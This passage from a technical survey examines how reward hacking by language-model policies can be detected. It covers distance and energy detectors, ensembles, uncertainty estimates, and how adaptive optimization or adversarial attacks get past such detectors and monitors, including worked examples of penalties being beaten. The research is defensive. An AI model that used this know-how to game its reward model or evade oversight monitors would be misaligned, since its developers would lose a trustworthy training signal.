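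Their theoretical argument covers the case where the method should work best. They assume that typical responses vary only within some set of directions in feature space, and that the learned reward is exactly right in those directions and wrong only in the others. In a simple network, training then leaves the predictor's weights for the unused directions at their random starting values, so prediction error grows with how far a response extends into those directions. This closely matches the earlier account of how a reward model's head can keep random weights. But a reward model that overrates wordy answers makes mistakes in directions that normal responses use all the time, and prediction error can't reveal those mistakes.

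The experiment also contained little or no gibberish, since Llama wrote every candidate response in the ordinary way. How the prediction error behaves on random tokens or optimized strings remains untested.

### A detector trained on known edits

The sparse-autoencoder detector in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, instead learns from examples of the changes it should catch. The researchers collected response pairs that a reward model ranked correctly, then edited them until the ranking flipped. They trained a small classifier to tell the edited pairs from the originals, using the difference between the two responses' internal features.

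The reward models included the Llama-based Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The table gives that model's AUROC, with a separate classifier for each kind of edit and data set.

| Edit | Data | Ordinary features | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Harmlessness | 55.4% | 98.8% |
| Added phrase | Harmlessness | 78.6% | 98.4% |
| Paraphrase | Truthfulness | 73.0% | 97.6% |
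| Added phrase | Truthfulness | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The added phrases were crude cues, such as a statement that the worse response is helpful and safe. The paraphrases were subtler and hard to detect from the ordinary features. The autoencoder makes the relevant differences easier for a small classifier to find, but it can't add information about the text, because it computes the sparse features from the same internal vectors.

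The paraphrase results may somewhat overstate how well the detector works. GPT-4o wrote the edited versions but not the originals, so the classifier may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style as well as the features that flipped the ranking. The detector also needs two responses to compare, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores each response separately.

A classifier trained on these edits won't necessarily flag a string of code fragments, even if the string activates very unusual features. Training the classifier on TOMPA's gibberish would be a natural next step, since the same reward model already has a sparse autoencoder. But the researchers trained that autoencoder on ordinary dialogues, so it might represent gibberish poorly.

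## Reward ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

Another way to check a score is to run the same text through several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, garbage that one scores highly should get low scores from the rest. Such ensembles have reduced overoptimization in several experiments. But they can't catch an error that all their members make, and researchers have barely tested them on garbage text.

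### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models into one reward:

$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$$

A reward model ensemble can combine its members' scores by taking the mean, the worst case (the lowest score), or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. The last two are pessimistic rewards, because disagreement between members lowers them. The table applies the three rules to made-up scores from five members, with $\lambda=0.5$.

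| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Garbage that fools one member | 6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Garbage that fools all five | 7.0, 7.2, 6.8, 7.1, 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.99 |

The mean ranks the garbage that one member scores too highly above the good answer, and both pessimistic rules reverse that ranking. None of the rules helps with the garbage that all five members score too highly, whose scores vary no more than those of the good answer.

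The variance rule can even punish a higher score. Raising one member's score by a small amount changes the combined reward by

$$\frac{\partial R_{\text{var}}}{\partial R_i}=\frac1k\big(1-2\lambda(R_i-\bar R)\big)$$

per point. With $\lambda=0.5$, this is negative once the member is more than 1 point above the mean, so an optimizer gains nothing by fooling that member further. If all the scores rise together, the variance stays the same and the optimizer receives the full increase.

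Both pessimistic rules need the members to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one of five members scored every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, the variance would be 16 even if all five ranked the answers identically. *RewardUQ* calls the penalty that centers scores around zero a crucial step that developers often overlook, but this penalty doesn't set the members' score levels on garbage text.

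### Disagreement as a sign of error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble members disagree most where they are wrong. They copied one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random head, and trained all its weights on human comparisons of summaries. To make the copies more varied, they trained each one on a different random half of the comparisons.

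A single human label doesn't show how often people would prefer each summary, so the researchers trained another model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them separate the ensemble's errors from real differences in taste. If people split evenly between two summaries, a prediction of 50% is correct, even though nobody could predict the next label.

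The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best, where 1 would mean that both put the comparisons in the same order. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in the error ranks. Adding members or using larger models helped modestly. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, which shows that calibration is a poor guide to whether disagreement is useful.

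Gleave and Irving also used disagreement within the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons and picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until it had picked 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model, though the existing data may have contained few especially informative comparisons.

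Their measure of disagreement would also work poorly for detecting garbage. They compared the members' predicted preference probabilities, which barely change as an already large score gap grows. If one member scores a string 4 points above a good answer and another scores it 12 points above, the probabilities are 98.2% and almost 100%, so an 8-point disagreement shows up as a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

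### Ensembles under optimization

Coste and colleagues tested how ensembles of reward models hold up under optimization. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each, which differed only in the random initialization of their heads and the order of the training examples. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training pairs and measure the results. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

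With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models, and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. With flipped labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four and five members usually performed about equally well, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

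The members also disagreed more as training went on. When the policy optimized the mean score, the variance between members roughly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with flipped ones. This is encouraging for detectors because it suggests that a policy that exploits the mean moves toward text on which the members disagree. With the variance penalty and flipped labels, the variance grew only about 20%. That figure is harder to interpret because training rewarded the policy for keeping disagreement low. The gold scores suggest that the policy kept it low mostly by writing better answers.

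These gains may not carry over to garbage text, because best-of-N sampling returns only text that the policy already writes, and because the small reward models were easy to improve. However, Coste and colleagues also found gains with ensemble members of 1.3 billion parameters, close to the size of the policy.

### Different pretraining runs and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. From the 25 reward models they had trained to study underspecification, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members came from different pretraining runs, while in the other they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

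The table shows how often the summary selected by best-of-N sampling beat one from the starting model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the results.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed eliminated about a third of the losses, compared with about a seventh for varying the fine-tuning seed. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation for their negative result. But pretraining five models is expensive, and most developers start from a model someone else trained.

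The mean usually did as well, or nearly as well, as the other rules, including a median and a mean minus the standard deviation. The worst-case rule generally did worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out individual mistakes rather than from detecting disagreement.

In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores showed overoptimization against a pretraining ensemble only when the ensemble's members were the smallest size. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimization. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can apparently miss a problem.

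Eisenstein and colleagues also identified errors that every member shared:

- Chat policies learned to write lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data matched the list format, but the share rose to roughly 50% during training with the ensemble and with three of its members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post.
- When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

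The preference data slightly favored length and copying, and training amplified this. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the habit of writing lists must have another cause. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the ensemble members can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

New random heads can expose errors in directions where the training pairs never differed, because the heads keep their random starting weights there. Suppose a garbage text has a feature value of 100 in such a direction, and five heads have weights of 0.05, −0.02, 0.03, −0.04 and −0.01. The feature adds 5, −2, 3, −4 and −1 points to their scores. These errors average only 0.2, so taking the mean score nearly removes them, and their variance of about 11 shows that the heads disagree about the text.

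Now suppose the feature measures length, and longer answers usually won in the training data. All five heads learn a weight of about 0.05, so each adds about 5 points. Averaging their scores doesn't remove those points, and because the heads agree, measuring their disagreement doesn't expose the error.

Random heads don't give full protection either. All five heads have positive weights in about one of every 32 unused directions by chance. A model with thousands of features could have many such directions, and an optimizer could search for text that extends along them.

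### Why disagreement tracked quality in one sample only

Bukharin and colleagues compared disagreement with quality in their synthetic setting, where the two reward models differed only in random seed. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On responses from their attack policy, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement was strongly associated with lower quality.

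Both results can hold because the samples cover different ranges of disagreement. Two reward models always differ a little for reasons unrelated to quality, and on ordinary answers they may differ for few other reasons. They disagree much more on some attack responses, and these larger disagreements more often come from a mistake by one model. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

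The −0.70 correlation also partly reflects how they found the responses. Their attack rewards text that the target model scores above average and the second model scores very low. The target's scores were similar in the two samples, so a larger gap between the two models' scores in the attack sample mostly means a lower score from the second model. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the second model's low scores matched the gold model's.

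The attack also avoids errors that both models share. Suppose the target overrates 100 kinds of garbage and the second model overrates 60 of them too. An attack that looks for disagreement will find the other 40. A disagreement detector tested on those 40 would catch all of them, but it would catch only 40% of the full set.

### The algebra of shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much averaging and disagreement can achieve when errors are correlated. They write each member's score as the response's true quality plus an error, after putting all members on a common scale. Suppose that there are $J$ members, that their errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. If any constant offset for the prompt is the same for all members, then

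$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error})=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores for one response, as in the variance rule. The expected disagreement and the error variance of the mean score add up to $\sigma^2$, the error variance of each member. If $\sigma^2$ stays the same, a higher correlation between the members' errors therefore makes the mean less reliable and brings the members' scores closer together.

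Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the mean error gives the number of independent members that would be equally reliable:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The table shows the results for five members with $\sigma^2=1$.

| Correlation | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
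| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more members with the same correlation cannot raise this number above $1/0.6\approx1.7$.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. Adding any function of the response that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases. For example, five scores of 7 could mean that a response has a quality of 7 and no member made an error, or that it is garbage with a quality of −5 and every member overrated it by 12 points.

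Detecting a shared error therefore requires either further assumptions about the errors or other evidence, such as a human judgment or an exact check of a maths answer. The proof doesn't rule out detectors that examine the text or its internal representation, because these use information beyond the scores.

### How search increases the error

A search favors responses whose quality the ensemble overestimates. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for best-of-K sampling, their name for best-of-N. They assume that the tails of the error distribution are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance $v$. If $z_k$ is the mean error on candidate $k$, then for any $t>0$

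$$\mathbb E\big[\max_k z_k\big]\le\frac1t\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[e^{t z_k}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{t}+\frac{t v}{2}$$

Choosing the best $t$ gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. On average, the ensemble overstates the winning response's quality by at most this much, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The winner's expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this bound.

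The table gives the limit for errors with $\sigma^2=1$.

| Ensemble | 16 candidates | 12,500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.35 | 4.34 |
| Five members, correlation 0.6 | 1.94 | 3.58 |
| Five independent members | 1.05 | 1.94 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, but correlation between members raises it a lot. Five members with a correlation of 0.6 have the same limit at 16 candidates as five independent members have at 12,500.

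The bound also covers an adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only under the strong condition that, given all results so far, the error on the next candidate still averages zero and has tails no heavier than before. A search that uses earlier scores to find strings the ensemble overrates violates this condition, because the error on its next string no longer averages zero. Afrin and Shihab note that their result doesn't cover training in which this condition can fail as the policy changes.

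The TOMPA attack shows how badly the condition can fail. On the Qwen-based model, the scores of random strings spanned only about 2 points, so their standard deviation was at most about 1. If that spread is representative, the best of 800,000 random strings should on average score no more than about 5 points above the mean. The better of the two attacks had that many responses scored during training, and it then averaged almost 25 points above the mean for random strings.

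### Measurements on real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab first checked their bounds in simulations with bell-shaped errors, and the bounds held in all 120 settings. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real reward models behave like the simulations.

They then had five learned evaluators score 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems. A small language model wrote the answers, and about 3% were correct. About 37% of the 120 problems reserved for testing had at least one correct answer. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct answer.

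| Rule | Correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Worst case of five | 10.8% |
| Mean of five with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

None of the rules differed reliably from the plain mean. The mean of five evaluators selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overestimated the quality of the selected answers less, but it failed to select most of the available correct answers.

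In a separate test, four evaluators had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. The effective number could be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured quality with another learned evaluator, and they proved that random noise in such a measure looks exactly like an error shared by all members. Two possible measures of quality had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

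In theory, two measures with independent errors would solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab used this idea to derive a limit on an ensemble's error that a developer could calculate from a sample of responses. The limit was too loose to be useful with the 80 pairs of answers available, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a more hopeful result for what they call "good" ensembles. They imagine drawing $n$ reward models independently from all those a training procedure might produce, averaging their scores, and finding the best policy under a KL penalty. As $n$ grows, the true reward of this policy approaches that of the policy trained on the procedure's average reward model. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling $n$ halves it.

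The ensemble leads to the ideal policy if the average reward model equals the true reward, but if every training run tends to overrate the same garbage, the ensemble converges to a policy that exploits it. This agrees with the algebra above, where adding members reduces independent errors but not shared ones.

The rate is also little use for judging small ensembles, because it multiplies a constant that can be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is $10e^{20}$, or about 5 billion. Real constants may be far smaller, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

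### Cheaper uncertainty estimates

Training several full reward models is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods. *RewardUQ* compared four of them in February 2026:

- several small network heads on top of one fixed language model;
- several sets of small trainable adjustments to one language model, known as LoRA adapters;
- repeated scoring with different internal values randomly switched off, known as dropout;
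- a single linear head with a calculated uncertainty for its weights, known as a Bayesian head.

The multi-head method penalizes each head for moving away from its random starting weights. This helps the heads stay different in directions that the training data don't determine, which is where the random heads in the earlier example disagreed. But all the heads receive the same features, so if garbage has nearly the same features as a good answer, they will all score it like a good answer.

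The Bayesian head calculates its uncertainty directly from the training features. Here $h$ is a response's feature vector, and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are those of a chosen and a rejected training response:

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1}h},\qquad H=\sum_{\text{pairs}}(h_c-h_r)(h_c-h_r)^\top+\lambda I$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 training pairs each differ by 1 in one direction and never in another. A feature value of 10 gives an uncertainty of about 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. This measure looks promising for detecting garbage that extends far into directions where the training pairs don't differ, and it doesn't depend on five random weights happening to differ. However, it would give little warning about an error such as a preference for length, because the training pairs do differ in length.

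The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings, but several small heads did better on one data set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a fixed language model worked much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, partly because they were more overconfident. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration on ordinary benchmark responses and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the ranking may not hold once a policy optimizes against these estimates.

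### Quantile intervals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range of possible ratings. The model outputs several quantiles, which are values that the rating should fall below with given probabilities. They use the median as the reward and the width of an interval between quantiles as the measure of uncertainty.

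Conformal calibration sets the intervals' coverage using held-out responses that already have ratings. Suppose there are 999 of them and the target is 90% coverage. For each response, the method counts how many neighboring bands between quantiles the interval must include to contain the actual rating. It then uses the 900th smallest count for every new response. If a new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its own count is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the interval contains its rating at least 90% of the time.

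This guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning the new response must be statistically indistinguishable from the held-out ones. Text from a policy that has trained against the reward model doesn't meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average, so even on exchangeable data the intervals could be wrong for every garbage response if garbage were rare. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it requires the model to learn the correct distribution of ratings, which it may not have done for garbage. They acknowledge that severe changes in the data during policy training could make the intervals unreliable.

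On fixed data sets, the method did identify responses whose ratings were easier to predict. The table shows the share of variation in ratings that the predictions explained, measured on the half of each test set where each method was most confident.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Reward ensemble | 39.5% | 63.2% |
| Best competing method | 52.7% | 77.0% |
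| Quantile intervals | 54.3% | 79.4% |

A wide interval can mean that people disagree about a response, not that the model lacks data. For garbage text, the network has to extrapolate the interval's width as well as the reward, and the width could be narrow for the same reasons that the reward is high.

Pan and colleagues propose giving uncertain responses less weight during reinforcement learning. In their example, a helpful answer scores 8 and a wordy, repetitive one scores 20, which raises the group average to 9. Because 8 is below that average, the update discourages the helpful answer and encourages the repetitive one. Their weighting shrinks the push toward the repetitive answer if the uncertainty interval around its score is wide, but never reverses it. The weighting also leaves the group average unchanged, so the update would still discourage the helpful answer. Their experiments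 cover only predictions on fixed data.

### A distribution of possible rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ensemble rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They treat a response's reward as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who can make low rewards more likely, at a cost that depends on how far it changes the distribution. The resulting pessimistic reward is

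$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A large $\beta$ penalizes changes heavily and gives the mean, while a $\beta$ near zero gives the worst case. The garbage that fooled one member in the first table had a mean score of 2.2 and a lowest score of 1.0. For that text, $\beta=10$ gives 2.03, $\beta=1$ gives 1.44 and $\beta=0.1$ gives 1.09.

If the distribution is a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For the same garbage, $\beta=1$ gives 0.37, which is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' actual scores could justify such a low value. This may be harmless for garbage, but the rule could also unfairly penalize a good answer that one member rates exceptionally highly.

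Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty, so that $\lambda$ would not need separate tuning. They acknowledge that $\beta$ and the KL weight have different roles and need not match. A KL weight of 0.01 worked for Coste and colleagues and would make $\lambda$ 50, but they reported good results in reinforcement learning with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. A large $\lambda$ would also magnify errors in the estimated variance. That estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five ensemble members and normally distributed scores.

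The formula can't recover information that the distribution lacks. For the garbage that fooled all five members, it gives about 7 unless $\beta$ is very small, and never less than 6.8. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether any real reward model assigns a suitably wide distribution to garbage.

### Evidence on garbage

Bukharin and colleagues came closest to testing on garbage when they measured disagreement on attack responses, although the attack had selected those responses for high disagreement. Coste and colleagues trained policies against ensembles, as did Eisenstein and colleagues, but the failures Eisenstein and colleagues describe are long summaries and unnecessary lists, not garbage. Gleave and Irving, Pan and colleagues, and *RewardUQ* tested their uncertainty estimates on ordinary responses.

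No published study seems to have measured an ensemble's disagreement on random tokens or on gibberish like TOMPA's. A simple first test would score the TOMPA strings with several reward models that were not used in the attack. Low scores would show that an ensemble can catch gibberish optimized against only one member.

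## Detectors under optimization that targets them too

Once a detector's output counts toward the reward, optimization favors text that the detector misses. Attacks on image classifiers suggest that most detectors fail when an attacker optimizes against them. No one seems to have published such an attack on an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for a reward model, so the evidence for language models is mostly indirect.

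### How a penalty becomes part of the target

Suppose a developer replaces the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda u$, where $u$ is the detector's uncertainty estimate and $\lambda=2$. The table shows three made-up responses.

| Response | Reward | Uncertainty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Garbage A | 44 | 20 | 4 |
| Garbage B | 35 | 3 | 29 |

Without the penalty, the optimizer would choose A. With the penalty, A scores lower than the good answer, but B scores 14 points higher. A developer who tested the detector on A would conclude that it works, but training would then produce B.

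A weight above 9 would put the good answer ahead of B, but a weight of 10 would also penalize unusual good answers. An excellent answer with a reward of 25 and an uncertainty of 2 would get 5 points, while the ordinary good answer would get 7. No weight can put the good answer ahead of garbage that scores 35 with an uncertainty of 1, because both get the same penalty.

A hard limit has the same weakness. If the developer rejects everything with an uncertainty above 5, the optimizer still chooses B. Even a very accurate filter can fail against repeated attempts. If it catches 99% of high-scoring garbage and its misses are independent, an optimizer that tries 100 such strings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 500 strings, the chance is 99%.

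The penalty works only if the reward model never overrates garbage that the detector accepts, or if such garbage is too hard to find.

### Targeted attacks on image classifiers

Image researchers routinely test whether attacks can fool a classifier and a detector at once. These attacks usually change an image's pixels slightly until the classifier mislabels it, producing an adversarial example. Attacking only the classifier is like optimizing text only for reward, while attacking the detector too is like optimizing text both to score highly and to evade detection.

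Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. None withstood an attack that targeted it. Two of the detectors resemble methods that researchers have proposed for reward models.

One detector estimated density by comparing an image's internal features with those of training images. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner added a term to the attack that penalized low density. The attack then evaded the detector, but it had to change the images almost twice as much as an attack on an unprotected classifier did. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because 80% of the time the altered image had a higher estimated density than the original.

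The other detector, which held up best, ran the classifier repeatedly with dropout and flagged images on which the classifier's answers varied. It caught 95% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 that weren't designed to evade it, and 60% of the first attacks that were. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's objective so that many randomized copies of the classifier would give the same wrong answer, and 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 these attacks had to change the image about five times as much, but people still couldn't see the difference.

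*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen newer defenses, some of them detectors. Nearly all the designers had already tried attacks aimed at their own defense. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

One defense, which trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images, remained partly effective. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, the new attack lowered one version's accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%, and another's from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues thought a better attack was unlikely to lower these figures much further.

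### A detector that was costly to evade

The best recent case for detectors is Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). Their detector makes six mild changes to an image, such as a 2-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and measures how much the classifier's label and confidence change. They tend to change more for attacked images than for normal ones.

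The attack on four CIFAR-10 classifiers used an objective that rewards wrong labels and subtracts a multiple of the instability. The table shows the results when the attack could change each color value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 9% |

At the highest weight, the detector usually ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones, but almost all of those attacks were harmless because they left the classifier's label unchanged. The attack evaded the detector mostly by no longer fooling the classifier. The equivalent in language-model training would be a policy that avoids the penalty by writing good answers, which is what a developer wants.

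The middle row is less comforting because most attacks succeeded and the detector was only moderately better than guessing. These figures don't give the share of images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. But among attacked images, the consistency score still separated correct labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 86% at every weight, which suggests that many of the successful attacks remained unstable.

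The trade-off may partly reflect a weak attack. Kalita and Singh tested no stronger objectives and do not claim robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken two detectors based on similar ideas. One checks whether random noise changes the classifier's outputs, and its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr's team altered each image until the classifier's outputs matched those for an ordinary image of another class, which cut detection to 17%. When they also averaged over the random noise, detection fell to 0%, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

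The second detector also checked how many steps an attack needed to change the label. Its designers had tested it against an attack whose objective combined four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched the straight line between the original image and a strongly attacked one for a point that passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

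Image attacks must also keep the altered image close to the original, a constraint that garbage text lacks. A small change has to both fool the classifier and keep its answer stable. The TOMPA search could use any string of up to 2,048 tokens, which leaves much more room to satisfy two goals at once. A KL penalty narrows the choice, but repetitive garbage can still incur only a small penalty.

### Attacks on energy scores and distances

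Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images resembles catching garbage text, because the detector must recognize images unlike those in its training data. An attacker makes small changes to an OOD image until the detector accepts it, or to a normal image until the detector rejects it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes such attacks on detectors that use softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance.

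Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked both standard detectors and ones designed to resist attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, almost all the detectors did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. Some had looked robust because their designers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

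Larger networks didn't solve the problem. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a small change to one normal image raised its Mahalanobis score on a large vision model from about 1,000 (typical for normal images) to about 2,800, well into the range for out-of-distribution images. Combining several detectors helped, as did relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the normal data as a whole. But in *HALO* (2025), even an attack designed for a different type of detector significantly lowered the AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance.

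For a reward model with a linear head, the earlier inequality between distance and reward shows how much room a distance detector leaves. Rearranged, it is

$$r\le \bar r+s_r D(h)$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of normal rewards. With 4,096 bell-shaped features, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal responses is at a distance of about 65. A feature vector that put all of this distance into the direction that raises the reward would score 65 standard deviations above normal, and the detector would accept it. With 64 features, the threshold is about 9, so the reward could be at most 9 standard deviations above normal. No one knows whether any text produces such vectors, but the calculation is another reason to prefer a compressed representation.

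Some image defenses keep part of their accuracy under a targeted attack. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on outliers adapted to the normal data. With one CIFAR-10 class treated as normal and the others as anomalous, its average AUROC was 87% without an attack and 69% under the strongest attack. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio add random noise to an image many times, then combine the median detector score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Their method outperformed earlier ones by up to 40 AUROC points under attack. They credit this partly to a calculation that doesn't use gradients, but that calculation protects less well against attacks that average over the noise.

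Other defenses come with proofs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) passes a range of possible pixel values through each layer of the network to calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence across all small changes to a foreign image. Training then lowers that limit. This gave useful guarantees even for kinds of foreign images absent from the training data, without much loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a separate network that has such guarantees. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends guarantees to standard detectors by using a model that removes noise from images.

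These guarantees cover small changes to a given image. A similar guarantee for text might cover every string that differs from a known garbage string by one token. For a 2,048-token string and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 262 million of the roughly $10^{10,460}$ strings of that length, so an optimizer could search the rest. Even for images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense yet combines proofs, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large systems.

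### How hard researchers have tested reward-model detectors

The table lists the hardest published test of each main type of detector for reward models. Mahalanobis distance appears twice because researchers used it both as a monitor and as a penalty.

| Detector | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Fixed test | Moderate detection of translated and scrambled text |
| Quantile intervals, Bayesian heads | Fixed test | Useful estimates on ordinary responses |
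| Classifier trained on sparse features | Reward-only pressure | Very high AUROC on the kinds of edit it was trained on |
| Mahalanobis distance as a monitor | Reward-only pressure | More warnings as reward hacking appeared |
| Prediction error as a penalty | Joint pressure, best-of-512 | More correct answers |
| Ensemble disagreement as a penalty | Joint pressure, best-of-N and reinforcement learning | Less overoptimization, but shared errors remained |
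| Mahalanobis distance as a penalty | Joint pressure, reinforcement learning | More wins in GPT-4's judgment |
| KL penalty | Joint pressure, reinforcement learning | Fluent text if the weight is high enough |

The joint tests were milder than the image attacks. In the best-of-512 test, Yu and colleagues drew every candidate from a fixed language model, so nothing learned to evade the detector. If one response in 10,000 were a joint failure, a set of 512 would contain one only about 5% of the time.

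Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a detector used as a penalty, because the policy can learn which text gets a low penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* and the ensemble studies report better policies under reinforcement learning, which is evidence in favor of the penalties. But the policies started out fluent, and the studies mainly measured average quality. They didn't train an attacker to find garbage with a high reward and a low penalty.

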